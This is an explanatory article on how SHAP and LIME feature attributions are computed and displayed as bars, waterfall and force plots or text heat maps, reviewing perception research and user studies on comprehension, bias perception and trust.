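# Bar charts and token highlighting as displays of why a model made one prediction

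## What an attribution score is and how it can be drawn

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as the details of a house or the text of a film review, and returns an output, such as a price or the verdict "positive". Many models use so many learned numbers that nobody can tell by looking at them why an input led to a particular output. A *local explanation* explains one prediction rather than the model's behaviour in general. One common form is a *feature attribution*, a method that gives each part of the input (each "feature") a score for its influence on that prediction. The scores for a row of a table are usually shown as bars, one for each column, and the scores for text as colour behind the words.

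A display of one prediction is a local explanation, so it doesn't support claims about the next prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that a feature can matter a great deal to a model overall but hardly at all in a particular case, and vice versa.

### Splitting a prediction into parts

A hypothetical model predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. Its average prediction is 22.5, but it predicts 24.5 for one house. An attribution method divides the difference of 2.0 among three features: +4.0 for the number of rooms, −1.5 for the local crime rate and −0.5 for the property tax.

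24.5 = 22.5 + 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.5

The 22.5 is the *baseline*, the reference output from which the scores count up or down. The general rule is:

**prediction = baseline + sum of attribution scores**

This property is called *additivity*. Not every method has it, so readers need to know whether a method does before adding up its bars.

The choice of baseline changes what a score means. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the baseline is typically the model's average output or its output for some neutral input, such as an empty string when the model classifies the sentiment of a text. In the example, +4.0 means that this house's room count raises the prediction by $4,000 relative to an average house, not that the rooms are worth $4,000. The same room count could get a negative score if the baseline were mansions.

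The scores are also in the units of the model's output, which are not always as familiar as dollars. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, explain a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its output for one person is −6.75, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes). A reader unfamiliar with log-odds can still see the sign and relative size of each bar in such a chart, but probably can't learn much more from it.

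### Where the scores come from: LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, gets its scores by trial. Each feature becomes a switch. For a text, switching a word off means deleting it. LIME switches off random subsets of the features, often thousands of times, and records what the model returns for each altered input. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to those results by minimising

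$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,[f(z) - g(z')]^2$$

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered input, *z′* is the same input written as a list of features that are each on or off, and π is a weight that shrinks as *z* gets further from the original input *x*. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperate. The players are the features, and the payout is the gap between baseline and prediction. A coalition is any subset of the features. Each feature's score is its average marginal contribution, meaning the change in expected output when that feature joins a coalition:

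$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

The house shows why the averaging matters. With no information about the house, the expected price is 22.5. Knowing only the room count raises it to 27.0. Knowing only the crime rate lowers it to 21.5. Knowing both gives 25.0, because in this model extra rooms add less where crime is high. The credit for rooms then depends on which fact comes first:

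| Order | Rooms | Crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rooms before crime | +4.5 | −2.0 |
| Crime before rooms | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | +4.0 | −1.5 |

Tax takes off 0.5 whatever else the model has to go on, so its score is simply −0.5.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these averages satisfy additivity and two other conditions: a feature missing from the input must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. They also showed that LIME, with the weights its designers chose, violates additivity, the last condition, or both. A reader can therefore add up SHAP's bars to get the prediction, but LIME's bars may not add up to it.

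However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the uniqueness proof leaves the function *v* open, and *v* depends on what stands in for a feature withheld from the model. One widely used version of SHAP draws the stand-in at random from other rows of the data. In an example from *AcME* (Dandolo, Masiero and colleagues, 2021), a 24-year-old man who weighs 88 kg and is 185 cm tall becomes a 24-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and is 193 cm tall when only the age stays fixed. The model's predictions for such unlikely people count towards the man's scores. A different rule for choosing stand-ins can give different scores for the same model and the same man, and both sets will add up exactly.

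Additivity is therefore not the same as *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, which means that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input being explained. They concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even there, but the chart would look just as tidy.

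### The same kind of number as a bar and as a colour

A bar chart of the house's scores has a vertical line at zero and three horizontal bars. The bar for rooms runs right to +4.0, and below it the bars for crime and tax run left to −1.5 and −0.5. The chart has no obvious place for the baseline or the prediction, but two related plots have room for both. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the last one ended. A force plot is a single strip in which positive and negative contributions point in opposite directions.

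For text, a usable example comes from shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, part of the documentation of a software library for computing scores of this family. The sentence is "I really loved this amazing film", and the baseline, with every word masked, is 0. The scores are:

| I | really | loved | this | amazing | film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.043 | 0.137 | 0.147 | −0.019 | 0.156 | 0.008 |

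The scores sum to about 0.47. A *text heat map* prints the sentence and shows each word's score as its background colour, such as red for positive and blue for negative. Here "really", "loved" and "amazing" would be strong red, "I" pale pink and "this" a very faint blue, while "film" would look almost uncoloured. Readers can see at once which three words contributed most to the prediction, but few could tell which of the three scored highest. A sorted bar chart would show that immediately.

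Bar charts suit tables better than text because a table has few columns, each has a name that makes sense by itself, and the columns can be rearranged without losing information. SHAP's bar plot uses these properties. It orders the bars by absolute size, shows at most ten by default, and prints each feature's value beside its name.

Text consists of *tokens*, the units a language model reads, each often a piece of a word. A text has many tokens in a fixed order, and they mean little outside that order. In the demonstration for SHAP's *text plot*, a model rates a film review of roughly 150 tokens. The software merges some neighbouring tokens into chunks (a form of *aggregation*), which still leaves 25 scored pieces. The top five by score are "But", "lovable", "impressive", "is" and "still". As labels on a bar chart, "But", "is" and "still" would be close to useless. The high score for "But"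 makes sense only in the review itself, where the word comes straight after a complaint that many of the jokes fall flat and opens the sentence in which the reviewer turns to praise.

In the same review, "is" appears twice as a separately scored piece, with a score of 0.484 the first time and 1.676 the second. A heat map shows each score on its own occurrence, while a bar chart would need labels to tell them apart. LIME's standard treatment of text gives the word a single score because it deletes every occurrence together.

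The baseline also varies more for text. Every house in the data has the same baseline, the average house price, but in SHAP's demonstration three reviews have baselines of −2.17, −0.72 and −2.18. Equal scores in two of these reviews are therefore measured from different baselines.

### How accurately people read bars and colours

Statisticians studied this choice long before anyone drew attribution scores. They use the term *visual channels* for the properties of a mark that can represent a number. The bar chart uses length, measured from a common zero line, while the heat map uses colour intensity. The heat map also varies area unintentionally, because the patch behind a long word is bigger than the patch behind a short one with the same score.

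Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ten such channels by how accurately they expected people to extract numbers from them:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along scales that are not aligned
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

They conjectured that people read an ordinary bar chart mainly by the position of the bar ends, with length and area as additional cues. That would put bars in the top rank and heat maps in the bottom one.

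Their experiments covered only part of the list. In one, participants estimated what percentage the smaller of two marked bars or segments in a bar chart was of the larger. They judged position when the marks shared a scale and length when the segments floated at different heights. Average errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as those for position. In the other experiment, participants read the same numbers from bar charts and pie charts, and errors for the angles of the pie were about twice those for position. Each analysis used 51 people. Neither experiment tested colour, whose low rank was based on the researchers' own reasoning and earlier work in psychophysics.

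The follow-up *An experiment in graphical perception* again found that people judge position most accurately, then length, then angle and slope, then area. It also found that the distance between two objects affects how accurately people compare them. This is a disadvantage of the heat map, where two strongly coloured words may be several lines apart.

Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the position and length experiment with paid online workers, 50 for each chart. Errors for length were smaller than in 1984, but people still judged position clearly more accurately. The study added pie charts and bubble charts in the same format, and people judged area less accurately than angle. Again, nobody had to read a number from a colour, and the one experiment on lightness was about how faint gridlines should be.

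Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made that measurement in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*. They showed 105 people single marks with no axes or labels and asked for each mark's value as a percentage of the maximum. On their error measure, where lower is better, position scored 0.212, length 0.236, colour saturation 0.279, area 0.311 and luminance (how light or dark the colour is) 0.332. The measure includes a constant of 0.125, so the proportional gaps are wider than they appear. People read colour less accurately than bars, although they read saturation slightly more accurately than area, the reverse of the 1984 order. The frame around each mark gave length and position a visible reference that colour lacked, which may have somewhat exaggerated the difference between bars and colour.

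This evidence concerns reading one value or comparing two, but people also use explanations for other tasks. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues showed participants two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and asked them to redraw what they had seen. The classic ranking did not hold even for two values, and the number of values on screen affected performance far more than the channel did. They also cite experiments in which colour did at least as well as position when people judged averages over many values. Working out whether the second half of a review made the prediction more negative is closer to averaging than to measuring, so the ranking is weaker evidence against heat maps than it first appears.

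### What the software draws by default

The default display depends on the type of data. For a row of a table, SHAP's software offers bars in various arrangements. For text, it colours the tokens and puts a force plot above them, which according to its documentation gives much more quantitative information than the colouring. The R version of LIME also has a function for text, *Plot text explanations*, which highlights the words that explain the prediction within the text.

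The colours have no standard meaning. In SHAP's text plot, red marks tokens that raise the output and blue marks tokens that lower it. In Argilla, a tool for labelling and inspecting data, blue marks tokens that count towards the predicted label and red marks tokens that count towards another label.

Ribeiro and colleagues used both displays. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, then drew the most influential words as bars beside each post and highlighted the same words in the text. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but the explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The bars show the weight of each word, and the highlighting lets the reader see that these words are part of a message header and have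 nothing to do with religion.

### Three separate questions

Experiments on these displays measure different things, and it helps to keep three questions apart:

- **Is the score faithful?** This depends on the method and the model, and no drawing can repair a bad score.
- **Does the reader read it correctly?** The perception experiments bear on this, though only on the part that concerns size. A reader can judge a bar's length perfectly and still be wrong about the baseline or the units.
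- **Does the reader then predict the model better?** Someone who understands a prediction should have a better idea of what the model would do with a slightly different input.

Success on the first two does not guarantee success on the third. In the house example, suppose a buyer reads the bar for rooms correctly as +4.0 and concludes that the model would have predicted 20.5 without the information about rooms. It would have predicted 21.0, because rooms add only 3.5 once the model has the crime rate. The buyer's forecast is off by $500, even though the score is a correct SHAP value and the buyer read it correctly.

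## Bar, waterfall and force plots compared on house prices

SHAP's software can draw the scores for one row of a table as plain bars, a waterfall plot or a force plot. The last two also show the baseline and the prediction, so readers can see the scores adding up. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether this helps ordinary readers, as they expected it would. In two experiments with 546 people in total, the waterfall plot made no clear difference, and in the first experiment people made more mistakes with the force plot than with plain bars.

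### What the waterfall and force plots add

Take the house from before, with an average prediction of 22.5, scores of +4.0 for rooms, −1.5 for crime and −0.5 for tax, and a prediction of 24.5 (all in thousands of dollars). A waterfall plot makes room for the baseline and the prediction by moving the bars. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a page of the software's documentation, the plot starts at the bottom with the model's expected output. Each row then moves the value up (red) or down (blue), and the top row ends at the prediction. SHAP sorts the rows by size and puts the smallest at the bottom, so for this house the value moves like this:

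22.5 → 22.0 (tax) → 20.5 (crime) → 24.5 (rooms)

By default the plot has at most ten rows, and if there are more features, the software merges those with the smallest contributions into one row. The model's output also has to be a single number. Lin and Fukuyama point out that when a model chooses among three or more classes, each feature has several scores, which one bar can't represent.

The intermediate values in the waterfall plot are running totals, though they look like predictions. The bar for rooms starts at 20.5, so a reader could repeat the house buyer's earlier mistake and take 20.5 as the prediction without the room count, which would actually be 21.0. The software orders the rows for legibility, and the model doesn't add features in that order or any other. Plain bars are less likely to cause this mistake because they show no running total.

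A force plot shows all the attribution scores as segments of one strip. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explain in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that the width of each segment shows the size of its attribution score, with red for positive and blue for negative, and that labels underneath give the names and values of the features with the widest segments. The positive segments lie to the left of the prediction and the negative ones to the right. For this house, a red segment runs from 20.5 to the prediction at 24.5, and two blue segments run from there to 26.5. The baseline of 22.5 is marked on the axis, partway along the red segment. The left end of the strip, 20.5, is the baseline plus all the negative scores, and the right end, 26.5, is the baseline plus all the positive ones.

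*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) notes that a force plot contains the same information as a waterfall plot. If people read one better than the other, the reason must be how that information is arranged.

### The experiment

Collaris and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on data about housing in Boston in the 1970s. The model used 12 features, including crime rate, number of rooms, tax rate and remoteness. The researchers picked two houses at random and drew the model's prediction for each as a bar plot, a waterfall plot and a force plot, keeping close to SHAP's default designs.

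The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and required at least a bachelor's degree. Of the 284 who responded, 267 passed the attention checks. Each person saw two of the three plots, one for each house. They varied the order of the plots and of the houses, so they could compare people who saw a plot first with people who saw it second.

For each plot, participants answered the same nine questions in random order:

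- Two questions tested ranking, for example which feature contributed most to the predicted price.
- Four questions were about sign, mostly whether a feature had a positive or negative impact.
- Three questions were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features or which features would together put the price above a given amount.

Afterwards participants rated how informative they had found the plot.

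Nearly all of the questions test whether people read the chart correctly. Nobody had to forecast the price of a new house, so the study gives little evidence on whether any of the plots helps people predict the model's output. A few questions go slightly beyond the chart. In one, participants had to identify features whose removal would raise the predicted price. The expected answer is presumably the features with negative scores. That will usually be right, but removing a feature can change the prediction by more or less than its score, and removing one with a negative score occasionally lowers the predicted price.

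### Results of the first study

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to about 4,800 answers, with an allowance for differences in ability between participants. Its coefficients are in log-odds of a correct answer. The reference case is a ranking question answered with a bar chart, which has an intercept of 1.94. The main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, are:

| Term | Coefficient |
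| --- | --- |
| Force plot | −0.74 (0.21) |
| Waterfall plot | +0.09 (0.23) |
| Sign question | −2.18 (0.18) |
| Additivity question | −1.98 (0.19) |
| Force plot × sign | +0.74 (0.24) |
| Waterfall plot × sign | +0.03 (0.25) |
| Force plot × additivity | +0.37 (0.25) |
| Waterfall plot × additivity | +0.21 (0.26) |

Adding up the relevant terms and converting the result gives the chance that an average participant answers correctly, averaged over the two rounds:

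| | Ranking | Sign | Additivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The type of question mattered much more than the type of plot. People could rank features with any of the plots, but got about half of the other questions wrong. Two especially hard questions lowered the averages. One asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a certain amount, with a checkbox for every feature in the data. Many people seem to have missed the word "minimal", since 52% would have been right without that requirement. The other asked what happens if a feature increases. Collaris and colleagues repeated the analysis without these two questions and found no substantial change in the comparison between plots.

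The force plot's disadvantage is clearest on the ranking questions. On the sign questions, the +0.74 cancels the −0.74 and the disadvantage disappears. This fits the plot's design. Colour and side both show a feature's sign, so it is hard to miss. But positive and negative features are grouped separately, so finding the three most important features means comparing segments across the groups. People also took significantly longer to answer ranking questions with force plots, while other differences in response time were small.

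The researchers raise another possible explanation. The bar and waterfall plots stack their features vertically, while the force plot spreads them horizontally, and people may be more used to reading a list from top to bottom. The study can't separate the effect of layout from the effect of showing features as forces pushing against each other, so it is evidence against SHAP's force plot as drawn rather than against every plot built on that idea.

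The disadvantage also depended on order. It appeared when participants saw the force plot first, but had largely gone when they saw it second, after practising on a bar chart or a waterfall plot. Most people who see a force plot in a report or on a website get no such practice, so the first-round result is probably more relevant to them.

Participants also rated the force plot as less informative than bars. In a path model (a set of linked regressions), the force plot lowered the proportion of correct answers by 0.062 in total, or roughly half a question out of nine. This total comprises a direct effect of 0.047 and an indirect effect of 0.015 through perceived informativeness. The indirect effect is hard to interpret because participants gave their ratings after answering the questions, and may have rated the plot as uninformative because they had struggled with it.

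### The redesigned plots

Collaris and colleagues found some of SHAP's design choices odd and wondered whether these had caused the mistakes. The plots use red for positive and blue for negative, the reverse of most diverging colour scales. The waterfall plot runs from bottom to top. The force plot puts positive contributions on the left, although the other two put them on the right.

The follow-up study used a waterfall plot reversed to read from top to bottom and a force plot with its positive contributions moved to the right. Everything else stayed the same, including the plain bar chart. Another 279 people passed the attention check.

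The new designs brought no notable improvement. In a regression on both studies together, people did somewhat worse on the ranking questions in the follow-up (coefficient −0.46, p < 0.05). But this coefficient is for the bar chart, the reference case, whose design had not changed. The drop therefore probably reflects a different group of participants, and shows how much scores can vary between samples even when the chart stays the same. People did a little better on the sign questions relative to the ranking ones (+0.52, p < 0.05).

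The force plot's disadvantage shrank in the follow-up, to a coefficient of +0.49 that falls short of significance (p < 0.1). The redesign may have helped a little, or the first study may have overestimated the gap. The paper's conclusion that the force plot was "consistently worse" is stronger than its data support. The advice to avoid force plots still seems sensible, since neither study found any advantage over bars that would offset the risk.

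### The case for the waterfall plot

Collaris and colleagues "tentatively" recommend plain bars because they are simpler and people did about as well with them as with the other plots. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing between displays that work equally well, but the evidence that these do is not very strong.

The researchers designed the study to detect medium-sized differences, so it could easily have missed a small one. On ranking questions, the true success rate with waterfall plots could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 92%, given the standard error of the waterfall coefficient, compared with 87% for bars. On additivity, where a waterfall plot ought to help most, the estimates favour it by 56% to 49%, but the regression doesn't rule out chance as the explanation.

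The waterfall plot's most favourable results come from the second round. The regression terms for its gain relative to bars when people saw it second were +1.48 for sign questions and +1.37 for additivity questions (both p < 0.01). Collaris and colleagues interpret these as a small learning effect, with the waterfall plot slightly ahead of bars on both types of question in that round. Perhaps people need some practice with attribution scores before they can make sense of a running total. If so, a single short session with newcomers underestimates the plot's value to someone who reads such charts every week. Nobody has tested this, and the study had no third round to show whether the advantage lasts.

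The waterfall plot also had no measurable disadvantage. Participants didn't rate it as significantly less informative than bars (p = 0.349), and they were about as fast with it. This is weak evidence against the researchers' suggestion that extra mental effort cancelled out the benefit of the extra information, though they did not measure effort directly. Perception research has found that bars starting at different heights are harder to compare than bars on a common line. That difficulty did not show up in the results either, perhaps because the software had already sorted the features by size.

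A waterfall plot is defensible when readers need to see how the model got from the average price to the predicted price, but plain bars are enough when they only want to know which features mattered most. Collaris and colleagues also suggest a hybrid, a plain bar chart that shows the running total on request, but they did not build or test one.

These results all come from one regression task. The researchers expect similar results for models that output a class or a probability, but they can't rule out a difference. Probabilities could well be harder to interpret, since SHAP's waterfall plot for a common type of classifier shows log-odds by default. The study also assumed the scores were accurate, and none of the plots showed uncertainty about them.

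### Knowledge of AI did not help

The researchers expected experienced readers to benefit more from the complex plots. The first study found no effect of AI knowledge on the number of correct answers. With both studies combined, participants who reported knowing more about AI gave slightly fewer correct answers (a total effect of −0.023, p < 0.05). They found the plots more informative, which went along with slightly more correct answers (+0.007), but the direct effect of knowledge was −0.029.

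This effect is small and appeared only after the researchers pooled two samples, so it should not carry much weight. Participants also rated their own expertise, on a scale from no knowledge of a subject to "demonstrated expertise" in it, so the result doesn't show that real experts read these plots badly. However, in a separate study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values*, Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa (2024) asked people with mathematical or statistical backgrounds and at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning to classify examples, first without SHAP's explanations and then with them. They concluded that the plots can confuse even this group.

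People who scored high on "cognitive skills" did better on additivity questions with plain bars (+0.60, p < 0.01), but the waterfall plot cancelled this advantage (−0.76, p < 0.05). The questionnaire measured how much people enjoy demanding thinking rather than how good they are at it. One item was "Thinking is not my idea of fun." Collaris and colleagues conclude that their recommendations apply to all users, whatever their visual literacy, cognitive skill or experience with AI. That conclusion is too broad, because the participants rated themselves and all had degrees.

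### What happens if the feature increases?

The most worrying result depended little on which plot people saw. One of the sign questions was "What happens to the predicted house price if the feature X increases?" The options were that the price would increase, decrease or stay the same, or "You cannot tell", which is the correct answer. But 91% of participants expected an increase or a decrease.

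A very simple model shows why the chart can't answer the question. Suppose that the model has a single feature *x*, say the number of rooms, and predicts *f(x)* = 3*x*. The average house has five rooms and this one has four. The prediction is 3 × 4 = 12 and the baseline is 3 × 5 = 15, so the SHAP value is

$$3(4 - 5) = -3$$

The bar points left. Yet the slope of the model is +3, so another room would *raise* the prediction by 3. The same calculation for other houses gives:

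| Rooms | Prediction | SHAP value | Effect of one more room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 | −3 | +3 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | +3 |
| 6 | 18 | +3 | +3 |

The bar changes from negative to zero to positive while the effect of adding a room stays the same, because the SHAP value compares this house with the average house and the slope compares it with a nearly identical one. The first row means that having only four rooms puts this house 3 below the average prediction, not that rooms lower the price. It would also be wrong to conclude from the second row that the number of rooms doesn't matter.

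In this example, a reader who knew that the model was a straight line and that the average was five rooms could find the slope by dividing −3 by 4 − 5. SHAP's waterfall plot prints the house's own value for each feature but not the average value. For more complicated models, even the average would not be enough. Suppose the model still follows 3*x* for houses with about four rooms but now predicts much lower prices for large houses, so that the average prediction drops from 15 to 9. The prediction for the four-room house is still 12, and another room would still raise it, but the lower predictions for large houses have changed the SHAP value for rooms from −3 to 12 − 9 = +3, so the bar now points the other way.

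*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this idea. The proof covers methods that satisfy additivity and that, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, base each feature's score only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions. If the model is flexible enough to bend in regions away from the input being explained, as ordinary neural networks are, any score from such a method is compatible with any behaviour near that input. So no rule based only on the scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising a feature raises the output.

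This is a worst-case result that might not hold for a real model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each example, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether higher values gave a higher output on average. Predicting the direction from SHAP scores was close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including a version of LIME, sometimes did much better, though not reliably. Two bar charts that look the same can therefore support different conclusions, depending on which method produced the scores.

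The house-price model used trees rather than a neural network. Collaris and colleagues do not report what would have happened to the two predictions, so some of the 91% may have been right about the direction, but they were wrong to think that the chart showed it.

Collaris and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the chart and relied on common sense, for example that more crime must mean a lower price. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, a 2023 study of SHAP and LIME that also used house prices, supports this. In its trial run, participants tended to project their own understanding of labels such as "crime rate" onto the explanation instead of interpreting what it showed. This is a problem for anyone checking a model, because a reader relying on common sense would not notice if the model had learned something absurd about crime.

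Professionals make a similar mistake. In an earlier study, Collaris and Hilde Weerts interviewed data scientists about attribution scores. The two researchers told Cursor, the Eindhoven University of Technology news site, in *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough* that many interviewees expected things the methods don't provide. Some methods measure how the prediction responds to a slight change in a feature, while others measure how much the feature's current value matters compared with other possible values. Some interviewees thought a score combined the two. For a 25-year-old, a high score of the second kind shows that being 25 matters to the prediction, but not whether being 26 would raise or lower it.

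A single waterfall plot can't show how a prediction would change if a feature had a different value. SHAP's documentation gives an example from a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted probability, but the waterfall plot doesn't show whether a smaller gain would have raised it. The documentation therefore uses a scatter plot of many people's scores, which shows that low capital gains lower the predicted probability more than having no capital gain does.

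Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct solution, which is to change the input and run the model again. Getting an answer with a guarantee can take many runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes roughly 20,000. But one run is enough to find out what the model would predict for this house with five rooms instead of four.

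## Judging a biased model from six tabular displays

The house-price experiments mostly tested whether people could read a chart. Someone checking a model for a bank also has to judge whether it is fair and how much to rely on it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (a 2025 preprint, published in a journal in January 2026), Zhanna Kaufman and three colleagues used six displays to explain the decisions of a loan model that favoured men. People who understood the explanations better tended to trust the model less, apparently because they were more likely to see it as biased.

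### The six displays

The researchers first collected 26 visualisations from 20 publicly available tools. Each visualisation explains a single prediction about tabular data. Displays for text and images vary less between tools because most just highlight words or pixels.

The taxonomy in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* describes each visualisation by 27 yes-or-no properties, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's influence, whether the display prints the size of that influence as a number, and whether it includes a baseline or the model's output for other inputs. In principle, researchers can use these properties to compare design features rather than software tools. But six displays are too few to separate the effects of 27 properties, many of which occur together.

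Two of the six displays were SHAP's waterfall and force plots. The other four were:

| Display | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- |
| LIME | Bars on either side of a centre line, a small bar chart of the predicted probabilities, and a coloured table of the applicant's details |
| ELI5 | A table with a contribution for each feature, from deep green (large and positive) to deep red (large and negative) |
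| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | A small graph for each feature, showing how the output would change if only that feature changed |
| Anchors | An if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction, with examples that satisfy or break it |

The SHAP plots, LIME and ELI5 show an attribution score for each feature, but Ceteris-Paribus profiles ("other things being equal") and Anchors do not. Readers of a profile have to judge a feature's importance by how much the output varies along the graph.

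Kaufman and colleagues used the same feature order and contribution values across the displays, with SHAP's order as the default. The results for "LIME" therefore apply to LIME's layout, not to how LIME calculates its scores.

### The loan experiment

The researchers trained a gradient-boosted tree model on US census data, using age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. On test data, it recommended a loan for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

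Of the 825 people recruited through Prolific, 818 remained after quality checks. The comparison of the six displays included 438 of them, and follow-up experiments included the other 380. About three quarters said they were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it.

Each person saw only one type of display, in seven scenarios. Three scenarios featured a man and three a woman. The last showed a man and a woman who were identical in every other feature, only one of whom got the loan. After each scenario, participants answered three sets of questions:

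- The comprehension questions asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no.
- The questions on perceived bias included whether the model was fair and whether it used potentially discriminating factors.
- The trust questions included whether the model was accurate and how far participants would trust it to decide on a loan for themselves or for others.

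The researchers added up the answers across all the scenarios. These are the average totals:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The type of display made a significant difference to comprehension (p < 0.001), perceived bias (p = 0.004) and trust (p = 0.03).

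The comprehension score mostly measures whether people can tell which way each feature pushed the decision. For LIME, questions about direction contributed 27.8 of the 41.2 points. This may be why the force plot did almost as well as the waterfall plot here. It did worse in the house-price experiments, where its weakness was in ranking features by size rather than showing their direction.

The two SHAP plots contain the same information, and people understood them about equally well. However, people who saw the force plot perceived more bias and trusted the model less. If this difference is real, the arrangement of a chart can affect how fair a model seems. But the p-values above are for all six displays together, so they don't show whether the difference between these two plots is more than chance.

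People also judged their own understanding poorly. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and their actual score was only 0.33.

### Why better understanding went with less trust

Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this link runs through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

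0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

The remaining direct effect of comprehension on trust was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). So a person who scored ten points higher on comprehension would trust the model about six points less on average, and perceived bias would account for essentially all of the difference.

This is not an argument against clear explanations. The model treated women badly, so people who noticed were right to trust it less.

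The link between perceived bias and trust may look stronger than it is, because the two sets of questions overlap. Someone who disliked the model would probably say it was neither fair nor accurate. That would produce a strong correlation even if neither belief caused the other.

The averages for the six displays only partly support the inverse relationship. The displays rank in exactly opposite orders on perceived bias and trust. But among the four displays with attribution scores, comprehension and trust are practically unrelated. For example, people understood LIME best, yet trusted the model more with LIME than with the force plot. The overall pattern depends on Ceteris-Paribus profiles and Anchors, which had low comprehension and high trust.

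The researchers attribute the low comprehension to the lack of explicit information. Displays that showed the size and direction of each feature's influence averaged 39.0 points, compared with 23.5 for those that left readers to infer them. But profiles and Anchors also contain different information, and the comprehension questions favoured attribution scores. Participants did not have to say what would happen if an applicant worked longer hours, which a profile shows directly. In the house-price study, 91% of people got that kind of question wrong. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of profiles did not intend them to show feature importance. The low score therefore shows that profiles are a bad way to answer these questions, but not that they are bad explanations.

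Participants also described which display features had helped them understand the model. Colour was the most popular, with 186 people calling it most helpful and 31 least helpful. For bars, the counts were 109 and 32. Only 16 people called the baseline most helpful, while 52 called it least helpful. The baseline is one of the main things a waterfall plot adds to plain bars, so this fits the finding that the waterfall plot had no clear advantage on house prices. Some participants also found SHAP's use of red for positive and blue for negative counterintuitive.

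### Can a display change how much people trust a model?

To test cause and effect, Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments, each comparing two versions of a display or model. The first used Ceteris-Paribus profiles. The other two used a new display that combined elements of LIME and the force plot. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*):

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
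| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding explicit values to profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Showing profiles on mouse-over instead of simplifying the display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment is good evidence that explicit values improve comprehension. Both groups saw the same profiles, but one group could also point at them to see the size and direction of each feature's influence. But the researchers reused the profile group from the main study instead of recruiting both groups together, so some of the difference could come from differences between the participants rather than the display.

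For the second experiment, the researchers trained a model that had to approve similar proportions of men and women, and of people above and below the median age of 37. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the biased model. People trusted the fairer model more, as they should. But it also approved different people, and participants trusted a model much more when they expected it to approve them or thought it would be right to refuse them (*d* = 1.26). This was far larger than any effect of the displays. Some people may have trusted the fairer model more because they expected it to give them a loan.

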